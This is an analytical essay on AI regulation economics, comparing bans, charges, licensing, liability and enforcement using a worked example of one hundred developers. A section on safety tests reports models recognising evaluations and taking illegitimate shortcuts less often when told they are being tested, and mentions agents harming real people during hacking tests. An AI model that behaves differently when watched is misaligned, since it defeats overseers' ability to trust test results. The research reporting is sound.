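Here θ is how keen a user is on the good, and θ × *v′*(0) is what the first small amount of it is worth to that user. Each unit costs *c* to produce, and ξ is the harm the user does to others with each unit. E[ξ | θ > *t*] and E[θ | θ > *t*] are the averages of ξ and θ among users keener than *t*. For each cutoff *t*, the regulator checks whether the cost of supplying these users plus the average harm they do is at least as large as the average value they get from their first unit. If this fails at even one cutoff, some price schedule does better than a ban.

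The condition involves cutoffs because users reveal only how keen they are. Any price that lets one user buy also lets every keener user buy, so a regulator that relaxes a ban can't let moderately keen users buy without also letting the keenest buy. The condition needs to be checked only for the first unit, because each further unit does the same harm but is worth less to the user.

Kang notes that the result extends to cases where people take one unit or none, as with a release. In the example, the developers' gains are already net of their own costs, so *c* drops out and there are two groups to check:

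- Among all one hundred developers, the average harm is $31.8 million and the average gain is $11 million.
- Among those that gain more than $10 million, who are the ten reckless developers, the average harm is $300 million and the gain is $20 million.

Harm exceeds gain in both comparisons, so a ban is best. If the reckless developers gained only $5 million each, the first comparison would still favor a ban, with average harm of $31.8 million against an average gain of $9.5 million. But only the 90 careful developers would then gain more than $5 million, and each of their releases does $2 million of expected harm for a gain of $10 million. The condition fails for this group, so a charge can beat the ban, which a regulator looking only at industry-wide averages would miss.

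Suppose instead that keenness and harm were unrelated. Average harm would then be the same above every cutoff, and a ban would be best only if that harm were at least as large as the keenest user's gain. But a tax equal to the average harm would then stop everyone too, so the ban would have no advantage over it. Kang remarks that a weaker correlation between keenness and harm favours a ban, which seems to me the opposite of what the condition implies, since the condition becomes easier to meet as more of the harm comes from the keenest users.

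Kang uses guns as an example of selection that favours a ban. If the people who most want guns are also the most dangerous with them, and the danger is great enough, the best policy that treats all buyers alike is to ban sales. If those people are somewhat less dangerous, it can be best to limit how many guns each person may buy.

Driving in California is an example of the reverse. Kang used estimates that Knittel and Sandler had made from the state's smog checks between 1998 and 2008. The drivers who cut back most when driving became more expensive also tended to have the dirtiest cars, so a tax discourages the most polluting driving first. The best policy was a tax on miles, with no ban or limit, and for most drivers the rate fell as they drove more. Compared with charging every driver for their own pollution, the average yearly welfare loss would have been $34.1 million under this tax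 and $47.9 million under the best fuel tax.

### Planning for the worst case

To use this condition, a regulator has to know how harm varies with keenness. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026, named after Weitzman's paper) assumes instead that the regulator knows how much people value the activity and how much harm it does on average, but not which users do the harm. The regulator can again choose any price schedule, and it picks the one whose worst possible outcome, given what it knows, is least bad.

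The best schedule for a harmful activity caps how much anyone may use and charges no tax below the cap. In the worst case, all the harm comes from whoever uses the most, so the regulator can improve that case only by lowering the highest amount of use. Taxing people who use less would burden them without improving the worst case.

When each person wants one unit or none, the choice is between a ban and doing nothing. Kang proves the equivalent result for activities that benefit others, such as vaccination, where the choice is between a mandate and no intervention. The regulator should ban a harmful activity if its average harm is at least as large as the average gain people would lose under the ban. In the example, the average harm is $31.8 million and the average gain is $11 million, so the regulator should ban the activity.

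A charge performs so badly by this test because the regulator can't rule out that the developers who stay in business cause all the harm. Suppose the regulator knows only that the hundred releases together have an expected harm of $3,180 million. A charge of $15 million would leave ten developers in business. If those ten were responsible for all the expected harm, welfare would be −$2,980 million. The true figure of −$2,800 million is not much better.

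Information about selection changes the best policy only if it tells the regulator that the keenest users do less harm than others. The best policy is then a uniform tax equal to the average harm, because the worst remaining possibility is that everyone does the same amount of harm, and the textbook answer to that is a Pigouvian tax. If the regulator knows that the keenest users do more harm, the cap remains best. For activities that benefit others, the directions are reversed, and a uniform subsidy is best when the keenest people do the most good.

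### How this reasoning can ban too much

A regulator that plans for the worst case will sometimes ban things it should have allowed. In the version of the example where reckless developers gain only $5 million, a regulator that knew nothing about selection would ban all releases, although a $7 million charge would have produced a net benefit of $720 million. If it learned only that the keener developers are safer, it would set a tax equal to the average harm, $31.8 million, and still no one would release because no one would pay that much. To correct the mistake, it would also need to know roughly how much safer those developers are.

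Worst-case reasoning doesn't always lead to a ban. If a reckless release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster instead of 1 in 100, the average expected harm across the hundred developers would be $4.8 million, less than half the average gain. The regulator would do nothing, and total welfare would be +$620 million.

A regulator with some idea of the odds should use them instead of assuming the worst. Suppose it is unsure whether reckless developers gain $20 million or $5 million. With a charge of $7 million, welfare is −$2,080 million in the first case and +$720 million in the second. The charge beats a ban only if the regulator is more than about 74% sure of the second case. Even a 50% chance of being wrong about which developers the charge selects is enough to justify a ban, because the loss from letting in the reckless is much larger than the gain from keeping the careful.

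The case for a cap also weakens if the regulator can put an upper limit on the harm that any one user does, because the harm then can't all come from a handful of people. For beneficial activities, Kang finds that a two-step subsidy replaces the minimum requirement. For harmful ones, the equivalent would be a low tax on the first units and a high tax on the rest. A government worried about automated scam calls might charge almost nothing for the first hundred calls an AI agent makes in a day and a lot for each one after that. The higher the possible harm per call, the closer the second rate comes to working like a cap.

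The most important objection is that the regulator may not have to treat everyone alike. Sheshinski and Green, in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, start from the known result that the best outcome generally requires different tax rates for different people. The state often can't set those rates, but it may be able to observe something related to the harm and vary the charge accordingly. Congestion is an easy case. A ride at rush hour delays more people than one at three in the morning, but it may also be worth more to the passenger, so a flat tax could deter the less harmful rides first. The city doesn't need to ban rush-hour rides, because it knows when each ride takes place and can charge more at rush hour.

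For AI releases, the equivalent of the clock might be a record of safety tests. If reckless developers save money by skipping tests, a $25 million charge on only untested releases would stop them without affecting careful developers. That would bring welfare back to +$720 million, unless reckless developers could cheaply run and pass the tests while remaining just as dangerous. A state can also combine bans and charges. *Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation* (2009) examines the best mix of a tax and direct regulation when the tax can't fully reflect the differences between people. In the driving example, that might mean banning the dirtiest cars and taxing the rest by the mile.

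More precise charges cost money to design and run. Dipasquale, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Prices Versus Quantities Revisited*, point out that the usual advice to set a tax equal to the harm is wrong when the tax has high fixed costs, as congestion pricing does. The state then also needs to know how much behaviour will change, because even a perfectly calculated charge may not repay its set-up cost if it changes little. The same would be true of a system for metering AI use. Kang adds that a ban may be better in practice even when a complicated tax would be better in theory, partly because violations of a ban can be easier to spot.

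### Which uses of AI have this kind of selection?

Neither of Kang's papers discusses AI, so what follows is inferred from how each use makes money, not from measurements. Fraud is the clearest candidate for a ban. A scammer's gain is the victim's loss, so the scammers who gain most from an AI tool also do the most harm with it. If a voice-cloning tool cost $500 a month, someone who wanted to clone a friend's voice for a birthday joke would give up, but a gang that steals $50,000 a month with it would pay. A patient who is losing the ability to speak might also pay a great deal for a copy of their own voice. A ban would stop the patient as well as the gang, so a rule requiring the speaker's consent looks better than either a ban or a charge.

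Hacking tools are harder to judge. Criminals and hostile governments would pay well for an AI system that finds flaws in software. So would banks and hospitals that want to find the flaws in their own systems first, and they may have larger budgets. If these defenders would pay more, a high price would drive out many petty criminals but not the defenders. A charge would then be better than a ban, unless the few remaining attackers did most of the damage.

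The example assumes that reckless developers gain more, which may or may not hold for developers of the most capable models. The largest companies may have the most to gain from a release, since they already have the customers, but they also have the most to lose from a disaster. If that makes them more careful, a charge would mainly remove small developers that take more risks, rather than careful ones. It might equally remove small developers that are harmless.

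In other fields, a small group often accounts for much of an activity. Kang cites a finding that 8% of American drinkers consume 51% of the alcohol, and suggests that patterns like this make the worst case more plausible. The evidence is suggestive, but heavy use isn't quite the same as selection. A hospital might send an AI model a million requests a day and do no harm with any of them. The worst case depends on whether the heaviest or keenest users do more harm with each unit of use.

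Researchers could test this with data like that used in the driving study, which linked people's response to prices with the pollution they caused. AI companies already have some of this data, because they know what their customers pay and which accounts they have closed for abuse. A company that had raised its prices could check whether accounts used for fraud were more or less likely than others to cancel. If the fraudsters mostly stayed while honest customers left, that would be evidence for a ban over a charge.

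## When is case-by-case approval better than a ban?

A charge goes wrong in the example because the regulator can't tell careful developers from reckless ones. Licensing lets the regulator check which kind each developer is before any release. An authority that was always right and cost nothing to run would bring total welfare to +$720 million, even if the developers were judgment-proof. Real testing takes money and time, and the authority will wrongly approve some developers and wrongly refuse others.

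### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose the test costs $1 million per developer, catches 90% of the reckless and wrongly refuses 10% of the careful. All one hundred developers apply, so testing costs $100 million. Of the 90 careful developers, 81 get a licence, and together they add $648 million. One of the ten reckless developers also gets through, at an expected net loss of $280 million. Total welfare in millions of dollars is:

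648 − 280 − 100 = +268

This is $268 million better than a ban. The table shows what happens if the test catches more or fewer of the reckless and everything else stays the same.

| Share of reckless developers the test catches | Total welfare under licensing | Compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$548 million | Better |
| 90% | +$268 million | Better |
| 80% | −$12 million | Slightly worse |
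| 70% | −$292 million | Worse |
| 50% | −$852 million | Much worse |

Licensing works better than a ban only if the test catches at least about 80% of reckless developers. If it catches only 70%, the authority would do better to refuse everyone and save the cost of testing.

A wrong approval loses $280 million and a wrong refusal loses $8 million, so one wrong approval is as bad as 35 wrong refusals. If the test still caught 90% of reckless developers, the authority could turn away up to 47% of careful ones and do no worse than a ban. Waiting for approval would erase licensing's advantage if it cost each licensed developer more than about $3.3 million, a third of what a careful developer gains.

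A reckless developer that fails the test has a financial incentive to try again, because a 1 in 10 chance of gaining $20 million is worth $2 million and the test costs $1 million. If each result is independent of the last, allowing two attempts cuts total welfare to +$63 million, and allowing three cuts it to −$167 million. A developer that can run the test privately and submit only the version that passes can effectively try as many times as it likes.

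An application fee can help with this. Suppose the authority charges a nonrefundable $3 million to apply and allows one attempt. A developer that knows it is reckless would now expect to lose money by applying, but a careful one still has a 9 in 10 chance of gaining $10 million. Only the 90 careful developers apply, and welfare rises to +$558 million. Unlike the flat charge on releases, which drove out careful developers first, an application fee drives out those that expect to fail. Some fee would deter only the reckless as long as the test caught more than 55% of them. But an overconfident developer that believes it is careful will pay the fee, and then the authority again needs a test that catches 80% of the reckless.

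High fees and long waits also favor large companies, which can withstand both when their smaller rivals may not. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, identify regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape policy to serve themselves, as a significant risk for AI. A captured authority could approve a reckless incumbent and refuse a careful newcomer. A ban without exceptions gives incumbents less to influence because no authority chooses which firms to approve, although a company may still lobby to ban something that only its rivals sell.

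### A model of testing, approval and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have been revising their paper since 2023, and its conclusions have changed. In the first version (2023), they model one developer and *N* households. The developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer can then sell the algorithm to everyone at once, or run a beta test with a small group of users and decide about wider release after seeing the results.

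The developer suffers from the side effects as any household does, but it ignores what they do to everyone else. Let *u* be the total benefit to users, all of which the developer collects through the price, and *h* the harm to each person. The developer will release the algorithm if:

*h* ≤ *u*

Society should want it released only if:

*h* ≤ *u* / (*N* + 1)

If 99 households and the developer each suffer the same harm, the benefit should be at least 100 times that harm. But the developer is satisfied if the benefit merely equals its own harm.

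In the model, approval doesn't solve this. The regulator can refuse any release that fails the second condition, but by then the developer has already decided how novel to be. Algorithms that pass still do some harm, nearly all of it to other people, and a developer that ignores this harm will aim for too much novelty. Compulsory testing alone also falls short, because the developer learns how harmful its algorithm is but may release it anyway.

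Full liability corrects all of these decisions, but liability capped at the developer's revenue corrects only the last one, whether to withdraw after testing. A developer that has seen bad test results will withdraw, because damages would take everything it earned. Before testing, though, it is too willing to skip the trial and sell to everyone, because it disregards any damages above the cap. If a beta test is mandatory, the developer can't skip it, and capped liability is then enough to make it withdraw after bad results, so nobody has to approve the release.

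This combination comes close to the best possible outcome but doesn't always reach it, because some algorithms differ so little from existing ones that testing them is a waste. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo compares testing them to repeating a clinical trial because an aspirin has changed colour, and suggests that regulators exempt them.

The result assumes that the beta test reveals the harm exactly, which may not be true for the most serious harms from AI. A trial can do this for harms that happen often, but it reveals little about a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 100, an authority would have to observe about 300 releases without a disaster. Even if a test revealed that chance, limited liability wouldn't stop a reckless developer with $1 billion, because the developer would still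 expect to gain more than it paid.

Later versions of the paper drop the assumption, so some uncertainty remains after the trial. Developers can also be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. In the newest version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that liability then fails even if developers can pay in full, because optimists don't expect to owe much. A tax set in advance could correct for optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But a developer that had to report its beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

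They now recommend release in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the algorithm to a set number of test users. When the results arrive, it approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw. The regulator relies on its own estimate of the harm throughout, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The best number of test users is:

*n* = *κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N* / *κ*)^(1 / (1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*

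Here *κ* is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, and *α*, which is below 1, describes how quickly the chance of such a result rises with the size of the trial. *Λ* is the value of what the regulator might learn, per member of the population, divided by the expected net harm from one more test user. For a population of 1 million, with *κ* = 10,000, *α* = ½ and *Λ* = 0.01, the trial should have 2,500 users, which gives it an even chance of an informative result. If the expected net harm from each additional test user were twice as large, the trial should have only 625 users.

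Approval fell short in the 2023 model but achieves the best outcome in the later one, where the developer has already designed its algorithm and so no longer chooses how novel to make it. The earlier objection still applies to developers deciding what to build next, which is a reason to keep liability alongside approval.

### What the model implies about bans

Rebelo told Kellogg Insight that banning the riskiest applications "might be useful, but it's not enough". An algorithm in a low-risk category can still turn out to be very harmful, especially if it is novel. According to the 2025 version of the paper, banning high-risk algorithms also leaves developers free to test moderately risky ones on too many people.

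These arguments support adding something to a ban, but in the model a ban needs no addition when a release can't be reversed, because nothing is left to decide in the second stage. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator should then allow algorithms whose expected benefits are at least as large as their expected harm and forbid all others. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't be reversed because anyone can keep a copy. If the regulator had to apply this rule to the hundred developers and couldn't tell them apart, it would forbid them all, because their average harm exceeds their average gain.

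The 2026 version is more favorable to Europe than the earlier ones. It describes the EU's mix of bans and supervised trials as close to the best policy when developers and regulators disagree strongly about the risks. America's reliance on liability makes more sense if developers actually know more than the state.

### Are AI safety tests reliable enough?

A licence for an AI model would probably depend partly on tests of how the model behaves, but a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is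 learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to near American levels within months.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure this change by giving Claude models a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut and, in some runs, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If licensing tests had the same effect as the line had on Fable 5.2, an authority would see cheating about a fifth as often as it happens outside the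 tests.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Its researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

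Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by two OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were also those that most often guessed the purpose wrong. An authority relying on such tests might refuse to approve a safe model because the model had misunderstood the test's purpose.

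None of these studies measures the share of reckless developers that a test would catch, which is the figure the example depends on. But they make it hard to believe that behaviour tests alone would catch four in five. An authority can also examine the developer, for instance by checking its security, its test records and its response to earlier incidents. An inspector could notice a missing test record even if the model behaved well during testing. Such inspections seem to me more promising for licensing than behaviour tests, although a company can also behave better than usual when it is being inspected.

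Some testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release while computing costs soared (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Tests can also do harm themselves. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. By October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A licensing authority that had to pause its tests would have to delay every application or approve models it hadn't tested.

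### Approval regimes in practice

China comes closest to licensing AI models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this filing works much like a licence, because officials question the models and a service that doesn't satisfy them can't launch. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

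A 2024 Chinese technical standard limits both kinds of mistake, but in a model's answers rather than the authority's decisions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a pass is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. China's system shows that a state can examine hundreds of AI services before release, but it is weaker evidence that the examination would catch the reckless developers in the example.

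Under the EU's rules, most high-risk AI systems won't need a licence, in the sense of an authority's approval. The rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and require risk management, good data, records and human oversight. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before it sells the system, but for most of these uses it carries out the assessment itself. An outside body checks some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed an outside check. A reckless developer will therefore usually assess its own system, and risk a fine if a regulator later disagrees with the result. This year's amendments postponed the requirements to December 2027 for uses like hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

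European law also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under official supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes proposed operating rules under which only systems not yet on the market would be eligible, and the authority would agree a plan with each participant covering aims, timing, methods and safeguards. This resembles the first stage of the economists' scheme, but there is no equivalent of the second, because companies choose whether to enter a sandbox and can sell most systems without entering one.

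The United States has no federal licence for AI models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems, identified by the computing used to train them, unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill required companies to take part in the tests before release but not to pass them, so the government would get the information a licence provides without the power to refuse release.

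In April 2026, Anthropic set up something like a private licence, called Project Glasswing. It gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as a real example of the limited trials in their model, and note that people had doubted any firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

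Later releases turned the restriction into a lasting arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. The company acknowledges that Fable will block some harmless requests, and accepts this in exchange for a wider safety margin. These wrong refusals do little harm if the user can apply for vetting.

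Vetting users, unlike licensing developers, addresses the problem that attackers and defenders may want the same model. It works only while the model stays on Anthropic's servers, where the company can cut off a customer it has misjudged. But Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves, and its rivals don't have to vet their users.

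## How do evasion and the cost of enforcement change the choice?

The sums so far have mostly assumed that developers obey the rule. Whether they do depends on what they expect to lose by breaking it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. People do it when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money to other uses. For someone who cares only about the average result, a ban therefore deters if:

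chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the ban

Suppose the government bans releases in the example, detects one violation in ten and fines the violator $150 million. The expected penalty is $15 million. A careful developer stands to gain only $10 million, so it obeys, but a reckless one stands to gain $20 million and releases its tool anyway. Total welfare is −$2,800 million, worse than the −$2,080 million with no rule. The table shows the results of other fines. Like the table of charges, it leaves payments to the state out of welfare, and it ignores any gains a developer loses when caught.

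| Chance of detection | Everyone releases | Only the reckless release | Nobody releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fine under $1 billion | $1–2 billion | Over $2 billion |
| 10% | Fine under $100 million | $100–200 million | Over $200 million |
| 50% | Fine under $20 million | $20–40 million | Over $40 million |
| Total welfare | −$2,080 million | −$2,800 million | 0 |

A ban with an expected penalty of $15 million has the same effect as a $15 million charge, and it drives out the careful developers for the same reason. If the reckless developers gained only $5 million each, weak enforcement could produce a better outcome than perfect enforcement. A $75 million fine with 10% detection, an expected penalty of $7.5 million, would then stop only the reckless developers, for a total of +$720 million.

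### Why high fines can't replace detection

Fines cost little to impose, but detecting violations costs a lot. Becker showed that if offenders cared only about average outcomes, the cheapest policy would therefore keep the chance of detection close to zero and set fines high enough to make up for it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection, any fine above $20 billion would in theory deter the reckless developers.

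But a reckless developer with $1 billion can't pay a $20 billion fine, so the government has to detect more than 2% of violations to deter it, however large the statutory fine. If the developer had only $50 million, the government would have to detect more than 40%. Becker accepted that fines can't be the only punishment when the harm exceeds offenders' wealth. In the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008), Polinsky and Shavell repeat the usual advice to exhaust an offender's wealth before turning to prison, because prison costs society more.

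Neither punishment works well against people abroad. If the authority could collect only one in five of its fines from foreign developers, a $200 million fine with a 10% chance of detection would amount to an expected $4 million, and even careful developers would ignore it.

Very large fines create problems even when offenders can pay them. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Also, if a company already faces the maximum fine for releasing a banned tool to a hundred people, the fine gives it no reason to stop there. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose the less harmful of two offences. Maintaining that incentive usually requires lower penalties for lesser breaches, although the state can also put more effort into detecting the worse ones.

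*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Becker's condition to India's data protection law, using illustrative figures. A company that would save 100 million rupees a year by not complying risks a fine of 2.5 billion and another billion in reputational damage. It will comply if the chance of having a breach and paying for it is above about 3%. Since the fine is already so large, compliance depends mostly on whether the regulator has the staff to detect breaches.

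A ban at least needs smaller penalties than liability, which required a penalty of more than $2 billion to deter a reckless developer. If regulators detect 10% of violations, a fine of just over $200 million is enough, because a developer that is caught owes it whether or not harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell consider this an advantage of punishing acts rather than harm when offenders have limited assets. A government can also keep liability alongside the ban. Suppose a reckless developer has $1 billion and faces the expected fine of $15 million. Adding strict liability would raise its expected loss to about $25 million, which would be enough to deter it.

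### What evasion does to the other instruments

Developers can evade licences, charges and liability too. They can release a tool without approval, hide the activity that the state wants to tax, or put a risky product in a subsidiary with no assets for victims to claim.

A developer may also pass a licensing test without deserving to. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes how a developer can do this by combining two models that would each fail alone, if the regulator sees only the system's behaviour and not its workings. For instance, a hiring service might alternate between a model that favours men and one that favours women, and look balanced on average.

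The next table shows what happens in the example if all ten reckless developers evade each instrument. It uses the licensing test that catches 90% of reckless developers and wrongly refuses 10% of careful ones, and the $25 million charge on untested releases. Evading the license or the charge carries an expected penalty of $15 million, the same as breaking the ban. Under liability, evasion means that fewer than 1 in 15 disasters leads to a paid claim.

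| Instrument | Welfare if it works | Careful developers that release when the reckless evade | Welfare when the reckless evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −$2,800 million |
| Licence | +$268 million | 81 | −$2,252 million |
| Charge on untested releases | +$720 million | 90 | −$2,080 million |
| Strict liability, with full ability to pay | +$720 million | 90 | −$2,080 million |

The reckless do the same damage in every row, but a ban also loses everything the careful would have contributed, so a badly enforced ban is the worst of the four policies. A ban may still be the best choice if it is much easier to enforce than the others. With a $150 million fine, the government has to detect more than 2 in 15 violations to stop the reckless. If it can detect that share of banned releases but not of unpaid charges, welfare is zero under the ban and −$2,080 million under the charge.

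### When a breach is easier to see than an unpaid tax

In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that such differences help explain why governments so often restrict quantities where economists would recommend taxes. One of their examples is Sunday alcohol sales. If a town puts an extra tax on these sales, a shop can record them as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through its books to catch it. If the town bans them, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open. Neighbours and competitors can also see this, and they report many violations of this kind, but they can't tell whether a shop has paid its taxes.

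In one model, an enforcer pursues a case only if a conviction is worth more than it costs to obtain. Proving a violation costs the same under a ban or a tax, but finding an unpaid tax costs extra. Suppose a conviction is worth $10,000 to the enforcer, proof costs $6,000 and finding the unpaid tax costs another $8,000. The enforcer will pursue breaches of the ban but not of the tax. If a conviction were worth $15,000, the enforcer would pursue both, and the tax would be better because all firms in the model do equal harm and a tax lets those that gain most continue. If a conviction were worth $5,000, the enforcer would pursue neither. Offering enforcers a bigger reward could make more cases worth pursuing, but it also encourages them to bring cases against innocent firms.

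The model assumes that shutting down the whole industry is better than leaving it alone, which is also true in the example of the hundred developers. The model's tax would select the right firms if the state could enforce it. A flat charge in the example selects the wrong ones, so the ban would have an advantage there even if the ban and the charge were equally easy to enforce.

Sexual deepfakes fit this account well. Anyone who sees such an image of a classmate online can report it, and the person it shows knows whether they consented. An image that its maker keeps private is much harder to find. The account fits badly when a breach happens inside a company, such as when a developer trains a model on data it has no right to use. Outsiders can't see the training, and they couldn't see an unpaid tax on it either.

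A ban also has to be clear enough for the authority to judge cases correctly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, as clearing the guilty does, because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law. If, of the companies it investigated, an authority wrongly cleared 20% of the violators and wrongly punished 20% of the innocent, the extra penalty a company could expect for breaking the law would fall by 40%. The fine needed at 50% detection would then rise from $40 million to about $67 million. Both mistakes are less likely under a bright-line ban than under a rule that depends on whether a harm was significant.

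### When enforcing a ban costs more than it saves

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, object that Glaeser and Shleifer mostly leave out how enforcement reduces the quantity sold. Governments spend large sums looking for drug dealers, who also spend large sums hiding. Whether enforcement is worthwhile depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if that figure is below one.

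Suppose 1,000 people each pay $100 a month for an AI tool, which is what the tool costs to supply, and the price elasticity of demand is one half. The government bans the tool, and the cost of hiding, confiscated equipment and prison terms doubles the price. About 707 people still buy it, but together they spend $141,000 a month instead of $100,000. Competition leaves the suppliers no profit on average, so all of that money covers the cost of supplying the tool illegally. The ban has cut use by 29% and raised the resources spent supplying the tool by 41%. A tax of $100 would have cut use by the same amount, and half of the $141,000 would have gone to the state.

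Becker and colleagues work out when enforcement is worth starting, assuming that it costs the government itself nothing. Rearranged, their condition is that each unit must do enough harm to other people:

harm > price / elasticity

Most estimates for illegal drugs put the elasticity of demand at around one half, so the harm would have to be more than twice the price to justify reducing use through enforcement. If a tax cost nothing to collect, any harm would justify some reduction in use.

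They also argue that a tax can reduce consumption by more than the best-enforced ban. If a threat of punishment makes illegal supply cost $200, the government can direct the same threat at tax evaders and tax legal sales at just under $100. Legal sellers will then undercut the illegal ones, who will leave the market or start paying the tax. The government still has to maintain the threat, but it has few people left to punish.

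This argument assumes that the government can choose the best punishments for tax evaders and that legal status doesn't greatly increase demand. It also requires officials to tell taxed units from untaxed ones, which Glaeser and Shleifer doubt they can do cheaply. And it deals only with total consumption, so it doesn't cover cases like the example, in which the keenest users do the most harm. Even where it applies, the argument doesn't rule out ending an activity altogether, because the best legal quantity is zero if each unit does more harm than it is worth to its user.

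Demand for AI may well be inelastic. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found demand inelastic overall, although hobbyists were very sensitive to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and estimated an elasticity just above one for a particular model from a particular provider. Customers can avoid one provider's price rise by getting the same model elsewhere, so the elasticity for AI as a whole is probably lower. Both studies cover ordinary commercial use, and buyers of scam tools may behave differently.

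For the worst uses, the elasticity hardly matters. A voice-cloning tool that costs a gang $500 a month and helps it steal $50,000 does harm worth 100 times its price, so some enforcement could be worthwhile at any elasticity above 0.01. A $20-a-month chatbot that writes pupils' homework is closer to the case Becker and colleagues have in mind. At an elasticity of one half, a ban would be worth enforcing only if the chatbot did more than $40 of harm a month to other people. A tax on it would also be fairly easy to collect from commercial providers, which already meter use to bill their customers.

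### What makes a ban enforceable

A ban deters better when breaches are visible and there are few suppliers, because offenders are then more likely to be caught. Close legal substitutes also help by reducing the gain from breaking the ban, and penalties deter more when offenders can't easily move abroad.

Offenders can partly control their chance of being caught. In the model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an AI vendor decides before any harm occurs how easy its system is to audit. Independent audits can raise the chance of detection without the vendor's help. Some breaches become easier to detect as they grow. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) considers a company that copies a rival's model by training its own on that model's outputs. The paper assumes that the rival is more likely to notice as the company collects more outputs. Under that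 assumption, a penalty of limited size can deter the copying entirely.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that a government can enforce a rule there cheaply. An inspector can visit four companies every month but not four thousand. Basu and Dixit (2017) describe the opposite problem, in which an industry has so many firms that each is "Too Small to Regulate".

A chokepoint lasts only if new suppliers can't easily enter. When the United States banned alcohol, most of the legal producers left the business, and companies that were better at evading or bribing the police took over. When there are many illegal suppliers, Becker and colleagues would concentrate enforcement on the small and weak ones, because driving them out raises the price, while the most efficient would stay in business anyway. At a chokepoint, the government can stop every supplier.

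Close legal substitutes can make up for weak enforcement. Suppose a reckless developer in the example could earn $12 million from a safer, legal version. Breaking the ban would then earn it only $8 million more than obeying, so the $15 million expected penalty would deter it. Substitutes also make demand for the banned product more elastic, so enforcement wastes less. This is another advantage of requiring consent for voice cloning instead of banning it, because customers with an honest purpose can ask for permission.

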